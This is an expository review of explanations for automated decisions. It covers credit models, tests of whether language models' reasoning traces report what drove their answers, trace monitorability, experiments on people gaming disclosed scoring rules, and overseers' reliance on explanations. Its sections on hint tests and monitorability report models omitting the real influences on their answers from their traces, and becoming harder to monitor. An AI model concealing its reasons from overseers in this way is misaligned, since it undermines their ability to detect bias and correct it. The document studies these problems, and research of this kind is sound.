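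Simple models remove some of a provider's freedom to choose between explanations. In one complex model that Cheon and colleagues trained, an applicant using 99 per cent of her available credit would have won approval by cutting this to 66 per cent, but not to 55. Another applicant, with a recorded monthly income of 4,100, would have had to earn at least 581 less to win approval through a change in income alone. A simple model such as a weighted sum can't behave like this, because each feature always counts in the same direction.

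Using a simple model instead of a complex one may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments on German Credit, a simple model was right 74 per cent of the time and a complex one 76 per cent, though small public datasets are a weak guide to how much accuracy a large lender would lose. A simple model can leave a larger or smaller share of refused people with a way to get approved. On the home-equity data, 22 per cent of the people the simple model refused had no way to get approved, compared with 53 per cent for one complex model. On another lending dataset, the figures were 16 per cent for the simple model and 0.2 per cent for a different complex model.

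Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where provider and reader had opposed interests. Simplicity alone is not enough, because the invented bank only adds up three numbers and can still send the applicant a true letter that never mentions her postcode. Preventing this would require the bank to show the rule itself to her or an auditor. If the bank published the rule to everyone, applicants could game it, and the bank might raise its threshold in response.

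## Tests of whether language models report what drove their answers

The invented bank could show an auditor its rule because the rule only adds up three numbers. If a language model reads each application instead, the bank has no such rule to show. The manager can read the model's reasoning trace, or a shorter explanation that the model writes alongside its answer, but he has no record of the model's real reasons to compare them with. Researchers don't have one either, but they can change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the trace or explanation gives that change as a reason.

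### Hint tests

Miles Turpin and co-authors showed in 2023 that a cue pointing to a particular answer could change what a model answered without ever appearing in its explanation. Many later tests follow the same steps. Researchers take a question that the model answers correctly and ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert chose option B, when B is wrong. If the model now answers B, the hint is very probably the reason, and a faithful trace would mention it. The score is

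$$\frac{\text{answers that switched to the hinted one, with a trace that credits the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted one}}$$

*CRoS* (2026) uses this strict version with open-ended questions, because a model can land on a multiple-choice option by guessing.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, used a looser score in 9,154 trials with 11 models. Every question had four options, and every hint pointed to a wrong one. In the main experiment, the hint was either a tag marking an answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believed it. When the prompt only asked for step-by-step thinking, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials, and GPT-5.2 did so in only 2 per cent. Telling the models that their reasoning was being observed made no significant difference (21.8 per cent). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised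 the figure to 100 per cent, though only to 85–90 per cent in a smaller experiment with more kinds of hint.

The figure of 20.7 per cent overstates how much the traces concealed, because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no effect. Without the instruction to report hints, the models did not mention the hint 3,008 times. In 70 per cent of those cases they answered correctly, so the hint had not changed the answer. Mehta's counts still imply that in 10 per cent of these trials the models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, so a reader of the trace would not learn the likely cause of the answer.

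Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. After the ordinary prompt, they said yes 99.4 per cent of the time, and Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and deliberately left them out. These answers are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model could answer yes by looking back at it. Mehta also accepts that asking about hints may itself lead a model to say yes.

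Telling models to report hints appears to produce false reports and change their answers. When Mehta gave this instruction with no hint in the question, models reported one in 68 per cent of 220 trials. Some of these may be counting errors, since Mehta identified acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and "I notice no hints" would match. In a side experiment of 660 trials, models followed the hint 29.5 per cent of the time after the ordinary prompt and 53.2 per cent of the time when told to report hints, while their accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent.

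Mehta suggests that writing about a hint makes it more prominent. The wording may also have contributed, because asking models to state whether they would "follow or ignore" whatever they found makes following sound reasonable. The questions also differed between the two conditions, so harder questions could explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, overseers who require a system to report outside influences make it easier to influence.

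Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers judge the traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, all from trials in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share classified as faithful ranged from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the ranking of the models changed with the classifier. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint as faithful, whereas the language-model judges in *Lie to Me* (2026) had to decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace relied on it to reach the answer. These figures are not comparable with Mehta's 20.7 per cent, which includes trials where the hint did not influence the answer.

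### Unmentioned reasons in loan decisions

Few loan applications contain planted hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the same logic to features that real applicants have. Their program works as follows:

1. A language model reads a sample of 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of an application that differ only in that feature.
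3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The program flags the feature if it shifts approvals by a statistically significant amount and the traces cite it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs with different decisions.

Researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In one pair of applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the reasoning trace for the refusal described it as a decisive problem, while the trace for the approval described it as outweighed by good credit. Across all applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decisions differed, the traces cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time.

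Five of the seven models favoured women, by about 2 or 3 points. Three favoured applicants with good English, and two favoured a formal tone. The effects are small, and a feature the traces don't mention isn't necessarily improper to use, but a manager who read only the traces would not know about any of these preferences.

To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply a secret bias in 40 cases, and it detected the bias in 34. The method can't find a feature that nobody suggests. Editing an application may also change more than intended, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate features for that reason.

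The program counts a feature as mentioned even when the model dismisses it, so dismissing a feature can also keep it from being flagged. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details in its traces, sometimes to call them irrelevant to the loan. Of 30 features flagged in the other models, 27 were not flagged in Grok, 10 because its traces mentioned them and 17 because their effect was not significant. A trace that calls religion irrelevant when religion changed the decision is worse for the manager than one that leaves it out.

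### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests are informative only when the hint sways the model's answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests will become useless as models get better at resisting hints. That had not yet happened in Mehta's December 2025 trials, where models gave the hinted answer 22 per cent of the time. But a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model would stay useful for longer.

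Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model assesses, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the answer, and predicts what the first model will answer about a similar patient. It then predicts again with the explanation in front of it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

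$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This score is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets, where the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The gain from explanations, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the models. The conclusion was the same when reasoning traces replaced the explanations written for users. Explanations helped most on a diabetes dataset, with a gain of 43 per cent, and least on moral dilemmas, with a gain of 6 per cent.

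Explanations misled every predictor in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest models and about 7 per cent for frontier models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for part of the remaining error, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that sometimes answers the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent achieved with its explanations.

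A good score doesn't prove that the model was reporting on itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They take this difference, which was consistent across all five families, as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was a sensible account of why a capable model might give that answer.

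### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose that postcode changes 4 per cent of the decisions made by the bank's language model, while income and repayment history settle the rest. The model's explanations mention only income and repayment history. Without them, a predictor gets 80 per cent of similar cases right. With them, it gets everything right except the cases that turn on postcode, so the gain is

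$$\frac{0.96 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 80\%$$

This is more than twice the best result in Mayne and colleagues' study. Yet the same explanations would score zero on a hint test that used postcode as the hint. An explanation can score well on the prediction test by covering the common causes, whereas a hint test checks whether it reports one particular cause, however rare, which is what a manager worried about discrimination needs to know.

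An explanation can also pass a hint test but do little to help readers predict the model's behavior. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a model correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. It switched to trade routes when the prompt included a Stanford professor's endorsement of that answer, but not when the user suggested it. A trace that gave the professor's endorsement as the reason would pass the hint test, but readers could not tell from it that the user's suggestion would not change the answer.

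*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that methods for making traces more faithful each improve one measure, and that the gains may not carry over to others. Developers therefore can't rely on training for a single test.

### Useful to a monitor without being faithful

An overseer may want a trace for the narrower purpose of catching a system doing something it shouldn't. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

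A trace can serve this purpose without being faithful. Suppose the bank's model tends to write "the area looks risky" about applicants from certain postcodes, but its decision would be the same without the remark. The trace is then wrong about how the model decided. The manager can still find the affected applicants by searching the traces for that phrase, as long as it appears when postcode matters and is absent when it doesn't.

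*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats faithfulness as one of the conditions monitoring depends on, so that a readable trace is useful only if it matches what the model computed. That seems too strong for a case like this one, though faithfulness does give the manager a reason to expect the phrase to keep working. If the link between the phrase and the decisions is only a habit of wording, the next round of training could remove it without changing the decisions.

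Li and colleagues argue that researchers need separate evidence for the faithfulness and the monitorability of reasoning traces. They studied questions where a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. A monitor model correctly classified all 22 test cases, half with changed answers and half without. But seven attempts to find where the appeal took effect inside the model failed, so nobody knows whether the traces describe its influence correctly. The experiment also doesn't show that the monitoring worked because of the traces, since a rule that used only the final answers would have scored just as well.

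Their study of security flaws is closer to the opposite case. Li and colleagues removed a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied the step of naming a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the step in the trace contributed to the answer. Yet the jury of language models described earlier graded these analyses less accurately than a constant guess would have. In one case it accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, although every function involved stops reading at the first null character. The jury misjudged the code itself, so a more faithful trace would not have helped.

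### Reasoning traces at the end of 2026

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called trace monitoring imperfect but promising, and warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling what their traces contained, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there.

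OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and co-authors, concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. It examines how much models can work out without writing it down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some changes of architecture increase unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

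In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Developers have noticed this too. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, and Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its traces remain legible and informative.

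These trends don't show how often current models leave out the cause of an answer. The hint and prediction results above come from models that are at least about a year old. The newest models would probably not do better without deliberate effort, since a model that does more reasoning without writing it down has more to leave out.

Training meant to make models' traces easier to monitor may work, at least in part. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models when their traces carried information about their own outputs. They tried this on three models whose traces earlier training had made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The pronoun experiment by Ferreira and colleagues suggested that training on overseers' approval can make traces harder to monitor.

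Many overseers never see the original trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave its customers only summaries, and Anthropic's most capable models left the trace out unless the customer changed a setting. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hesitations and reversals that show how unsure the model was, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it is. The summary could therefore mislead the manager even when the trace is faithful.

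### What an overseer can infer from a trace

A trace that mentions a cause is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how much the cause mattered. In Mehta's main experiment, models gave the hinted answer in 32 per cent of the trials where they mentioned the hint and in 13 per cent of those where they did not, though most of the mentions came from trials where the prompt required them. If the trace for a refused loan mentions postcode, the manager should test the system at once, whether the trace gives postcode as a ground for refusal or dismisses it.

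Silence is much weaker evidence, as a rough example illustrates. Suppose postcode decided 10 per cent of the refusals, and traces mention it in 12.4 per cent of those cases, as Claude Sonnet 4's did for religion, and in 1 per cent of the others. Suppose instead that the manager orders the model to report such influences, and it mentions postcode in 88 per cent of the refusals that postcode decided and in 68 per cent of the others. The last two figures are about the rates Mehta found for hints that were present and absent.

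| | Chance that postcode decided the refusal, if the trace mentions it | If the trace does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 58% | 9% |
| Trace written under orders to report influences | 13% | 4% |

With an ordinary trace, silence lowers the chance only from 10 to 9 per cent, so the manager learns almost nothing. Under orders, silence becomes more informative and a mention loses most of its value as evidence. The order may also change the decisions, as it seems to have done in Mehta's side experiment. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites an earlier hint study that similarly concluded that monitoring ordinary traces can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

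A careful reader who knows the error rates can draw these inferences, but they don't show how people actually read traces. A manager who doesn't know the rates can still use an explanation to make a prediction. If it gives low income as the reason for a refusal, he can raise the income on a copy of the application and see whether the model approves it. He can do the same with postcode and other features that the trace never mentions, but he will need to test many applications. A feature that shifts approvals by 3.7 percentage points changes the result, on balance, for about one application in 27, so a test on ten could easily show no effect.

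## Experiments with people who are being scored

In the formal models, a person who knows the decision rule makes the easiest change that gets her what she wants. A few experiments have tested how closely real people behave this way. In the most realistic one, a phone app in Nairobi paid people according to what it inferred about them from their calls and texts.

### An app that paid people for seeming rich

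In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) imitated lending apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender, and some borrowers were learning how to raise their scores. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations barred the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people for appearing to have a certain trait, such as a high income.

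The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, and an app recorded more than 1,000 measures of how each person used the phone. In some weeks the app paid a flat amount, which showed people's normal behaviour. In other weeks it paid for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change that behaviour. In the last phase, it offered up to 1,000 shillings a week to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner.

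Some participants learned only the trait and the reward, while others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example formula in their online appendix: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

The standard rule for income rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. Compared with flat-rate weeks, participants who didn't see the rule made 4.7 fewer calls a week and sent 12.5 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who saw it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four differences is statistically significant by itself, but across all the traits the researchers tried, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5 per cent of the estimates when the rule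 was hidden and in 75.4 per cent when people could see it.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers compared a standard rule with one designed to expect gaming. They measured the typical error of each, meaning the gap between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid if it had known her true trait. (This is the root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight.) Averaged over all the traits, the results were:

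| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule designed to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. A provider that switched to the second rule when it disclosed the formula would have limited the increase to 9.3 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.13. The standard errors on these two percentages are about 6 and 4 percentage points, so the exact sizes are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), used fewer traits and reported increases of 23 and 8 per cent.

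The second rule uses the responses measured in the earlier weeks. Suppose a rule pays *β* for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by an amount *Δ* costs a person ½*cΔ*². She does best by choosing *Δ* = *β*/*c*. If *x* is her normal amount of the behaviour, *y* is the payment her true trait deserves and *α* is a fixed payment, the rule solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta\left(x + \frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

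A standard rule leaves out the term *β*/*c*, as if nobody would respond.

With money in US cents, *c* was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents per text and added 0.625 cents per call. The model therefore predicts that a typical person who sees this rule will send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call a week. The rule designed to account for gaming cut the penalty per text to 0.107 cents but left the reward for calls almost unchanged.

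Gaming does damage because people differ in how well they do it, so the provider can't tell a high earner from someone who is good at gaming. If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the provider could correct for it by adjusting the fixed payment. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as a person at the 10th.

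### How well the model predicted people

Several assumptions of strategic classification held reasonably well in the Nairobi experiment. People responded to incentives, they responded more where it was easy to change their behavior, and doubling a reward roughly doubled the response, as the model's quadratic cost function implies. Penalties had less effect than rewards, which the model does not predict.

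Some features were also linked. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call them. Most of these side effects were too small to measure, and the researchers set them to zero when they built their rules.

The model's biggest failure was that it overestimated gaming. It predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the rule designed to account for gaming was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Like the model, they generally expected behaviour to be easier to change than it was.

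Low stakes may explain part of the shortfall. A participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, but very little of that depended on small changes. Under the standard income rule, a typical person who made exactly the changes the model recommends would have earned about 5 cents more. An applicant just below a lender's threshold has a much stronger reason to act, because one small change can gain her a whole loan. Disclosure did little harm to the accuracy of the standard income rule, whose error rose from $3.55 to $3.68, well within the margin of uncertainty.

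In other respects, the experiment made gaming easier than it usually is, since few refusal letters come with a formula, a calculator and instructions for using them. Each formula had at most three features, and the researchers rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. According to Björkegren and colleagues, every participant also heard a discussion of how to change different kinds of phone use when they joined.

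### Acting on guesses

People's behaviour changed even when the formula was kept secret. In that case, 35 per cent of the estimated effects were statistically significant, about seven times as many as chance would produce, and more of these went against the formula than with it. Some of this may be ordinary drift in phone use, because the flat-rate weeks used for comparison came from earlier in the study. But people who were told to act like high earners also had a reason to try something, and no way to find out what worked.

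These guesses did little harm to the provider. The standard rule's error was $3.66 on data from flat-rate weeks and $3.78 when people were responding to a hidden formula, a difference that could be due to chance. Any harm was mainly to the participants, who may have changed how they used their phones and earned less as a result.

Secrecy made the lender less accurate in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, but in Nairobi the rule designed to account for gaming was more accurate when it was kept secret, with an error of $3.71 compared with $4.13 when it was disclosed. The difference may come from how people were rewarded. Ghalme and colleagues' borrowers had to cross a threshold, so those who misjudged it slightly could lose the whole loan. The Kenyan app paid a little more or less for each call and text, so a small misjudgement had little effect. Lending decisions usually have a threshold,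 so the Kenyan result is a weak argument for secrecy in lending.

People also adapt when they know only that a machine will judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. People presented themselves as more analytical when they believed that an AI was assessing them. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect and trace it to a common belief that AI values analytical qualities above intuition and emotion. Changing that belief weakened the effect.

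A shared belief of this kind could cause an employer more trouble than the scattered guesses in Nairobi. If every applicant exaggerated her analytical side equally, their ranking would stay the same. But applicants who hold the belief more strongly will exaggerate more, and the employer may mistake this for a real difference. An employer that announces it uses AI but doesn't say what the system looks for prevents adaptation that requires knowing the rule, but leaves the belief in place, whether or not it is true of that system.

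### Which explanation helps people reapply

The Kenyan participants saw either a whole formula or nothing. Most rejected applicants get something in between, such as a counterfactual or a list of reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared these partial explanations in three online experiments.

Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and a weighted sum that participants never saw decided who got in. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The students were short of money and might lose their homes, so the plan had to succeed quickly. Participants earned a 5-cent bonus for a successful two-semester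 plan and 1 cent for a successful three-semester plan.

The employer gave feedback either as a counterfactual, which showed a star rating that would have been accepted, or as reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. The algorithm had no data on the course timetable. On some timetables, a student could finish the courses that the feedback pointed to in two semesters. On others, those courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have worked in two. The second kind of timetable represents everything in an applicant's life that a provider doesn't know, which was Barocas and colleagues' main worry about counterfactuals.

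In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the alternative and the second is for reason codes. The semester figures are averages over successful plans.

| Alternative to reason codes | People analysed | Successful reapplications | Semesters needed on the awkward timetables | Share who preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
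| Feature attributions, as a bar chart | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

With a single counterfactual, participants succeeded no more often than with reason codes, and on the awkward timetables their plans were slower. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three, compared with about half under reason codes. This is a large effect by the usual standards. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, plans made with it were slightly faster, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

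Most participants followed the counterfactual. Participants with reason codes mentioned time more often when they explained their choices, and many moved on to the second most important skill when courses in the first came too late. The bar chart, which showed how much each skill counted, seems to have made people less flexible. One participant took two courses in a skill because it looked nearly twice as important as the others.

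The counterfactuals were all true, and any student who followed one exactly would have been accepted, as Vo and colleagues' guarantee implies. The participants who failed had departed from the advice, sometimes to save time. But on the awkward timetables a better plan was available, and the counterfactual made people less likely to choose it.

Two counterfactuals made success much more likely, which complicates the case for reason codes. If the overall success rates in the third experiment also held on the awkward timetables, two counterfactuals would get about 4 out of 100 students accepted after two semesters and another 84 after three, and about 12 would fail. Reason codes would get about 46 accepted after two semesters and another 26 after three, and about 28 would fail. Reason codes would therefore be better for a student who is about to be evicted, but not for one who can wait.

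The second counterfactual was most useful when it offered a real alternative. On timetables where one of the two could be finished in two semesters, participants usually chose that one, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. This supports Wachter and colleagues' suggestion to provide several varied counterfactuals, as long as at least one fits the applicant's circumstances.

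These reason codes were more informative than those in a typical refusal letter, because they ranked the skills by their weight in the rule and participants knew that more stars were always better. A bank's codes might therefore do worse.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the awkward timetables are closer to real life, since no algorithm can know everything that matters to a person. That is plausible, but they designed those timetables to make the counterfactual slow and only one plan fast. The experiments show that a true counterfactual can mislead people in this way, but not how often it does. The participants were also planning for fictional students, with only a few cents at stake.

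About three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the other explanation to reason codes, mostly because it was more specific or easier to read. A provider that chose explanations by customer preference would have chosen the single counterfactual, which was never much better than reason codes and sometimes much worse.

### Spreading effort too evenly

People also make mistakes when they know how much each feature counts. Ebrahimi and colleagues modelled applicants who misjudge a rule's weights and tested the idea in a user study. Participants had a limited budget for improving several features. Each feature took more of the budget to change the further they moved it, in three steps, so putting the whole budget into one feature was not the best choice.

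Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, as assumed in the model. The bias grew when the rule had more features or when its weights were more unequal. The Kenyan participants saw rules with at most three features. Lending rules often have many more, so the bias may be worse there.

When the weights were similar, some participants put too much into whichever feature started lower. The formula for misjudged weights doesn't predict this, but a preference for balance would. That preference could also explain some of the main result, because someone who likes to even out the features will put too little into the most important one even if she understands the weights perfectly. A provider that wants to help might correct a misjudged weight with clearer numbers, but a person who prefers balance would probably need a specific recommendation.

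The bar chart in Upadhyay and colleagues' second experiment seems to have had nearly the opposite effect, since it made people stick with the top skill. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because the hard part of one was dividing a budget and the hard part of the other was noticing that the most important skill would take too long. Still, a single fixed distortion of the weights probably doesn't describe how people respond to every kind of explanation.

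### Untested assumptions

The explanations in Nairobi and in the internship experiments were true, apart from some rounding. The experiments therefore can't show what people do with an unfaithful explanation, such as one that reverses the weights or comes from a simplified copy of the rule. Vo and colleagues found that such copies can lead most people to harm themselves, but the only evidence for this still comes from simulated applicants. Real people might do better than the simulated ones if they distrust the explanation, or worse if they also misread it.

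These experiments also did not limit the number of places, so nobody lost out because others had followed the same advice. Björkegren and colleagues used the responses they had measured to simulate a provider that keeps retraining a standard rule on its latest data. After about four rounds, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the rule designed to account for gaming, but then it got worse. The rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than if the provider had never retrained it.

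No experiment measured whether people truly improved, and this is the most important gap. In the internship experiments, the researchers decided that each course added a star, and nobody checked whether a student with more stars would be a better intern. People who describe themselves to an AI as more analytical may not think any differently.

In Nairobi, the researchers compared each payment with a fixed trait, such as the income a person had reported when she joined. Making more calls for a week was unlikely to change that income, so the researchers could reasonably treat the extra calls as gaming. But the same measure would be misleading for a lender whose published rule led people to pay off their debts, because it would count their improvement as an error caused by disclosure.

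## Experiments with overseers judging single outputs

Applicants use explanations to decide what to change, whereas overseers use them to decide whether to accept an output. A radiologist who sees an AI system's diagnosis beside a scan has to judge whether it is right, and may have little to help her except the explanation and her own training. An explanation can make her better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, or it can just make her more likely to accept any diagnosis the system gives. The second effect increases what researchers call overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

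### Accepting more or judging better

Two rates help distinguish whether explanations make an overseer less strict or better at judging. The hit rate *H* is the share of right outputs she accepts, and the false-acceptance rate *F* is the share of wrong outputs she accepts. Suppose she accepts 60 per cent of right outputs and 50 per cent of wrong ones without explanations. If explanations raise these rates to 75 and 66 per cent, she has become less strict but no better at judging. If the rates become 75 and 50 per cent, her judgement has improved.

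Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of detection, puts a number on each effect:

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad \text{lean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,z(H) + z(F)\,\right]$$

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the overseer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A higher lean (psychologists call it the criterion) means she accepts outputs more readily. In the example, if the shares of right and wrong outputs she accepts rise from 60 and 50 per cent to 75 and 66, her sensitivity barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.26, but her lean rises from 0.13 to 0.54. If the shares go to 75 and 50 instead, her sensitivity rises to 0.67.

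Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both rates for the kinds of explanation that language models usually provide. They showed high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could follow but not solve. Each person saw eight problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people. The sensitivity and lean in this table are calculated from the first two columns.

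| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Lean | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 41.9% |
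| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 40.9% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers from about 60 to 75 per cent (61 to 76 in another of the paper's tables) and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. This is a better result than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That description fits the one-sided argument better, although the argument also raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

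People shown arguments for and against an answer had the best precision, and 59 per cent of the answers they accepted were right. The arguments improved people's sensitivity about as much as traces did, but without making people more willing to accept answers.

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. People who saw no explanation did worst on this measure. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the topics, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably right, but the result also means that every explanation tested made people's acceptances somewhat more reliable.

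The sample is too small to rank the formats with confidence. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7 points lower with arguments on both sides, a difference of about one standard error. Acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher with traces, a difference of about two. Judgements by the same person are also correlated, which makes both differences less certain.

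Even if the figures are exact, the best format depends on how often the system is wrong. When half the outputs are wrong, as in the experiment, arguments for and against are better than traces if accepting a wrong output does slightly more harm than rejecting a right one. If only 10 per cent were wrong, overseers given arguments on both sides would accept 0.7 fewer wrong outputs in every 100 than those given traces, but would reject 6.6 more right ones. The arguments would then be better only if accepting a wrong output did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

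### What readers take from a trace

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written these after the answer was produced. They said yes for only 57 per cent of the traces, the only format the answering model had produced while reaching its answer.

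When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Failing to make sense of a trace apparently made them usefully cautious, while being able to follow one led them to accept most answers.

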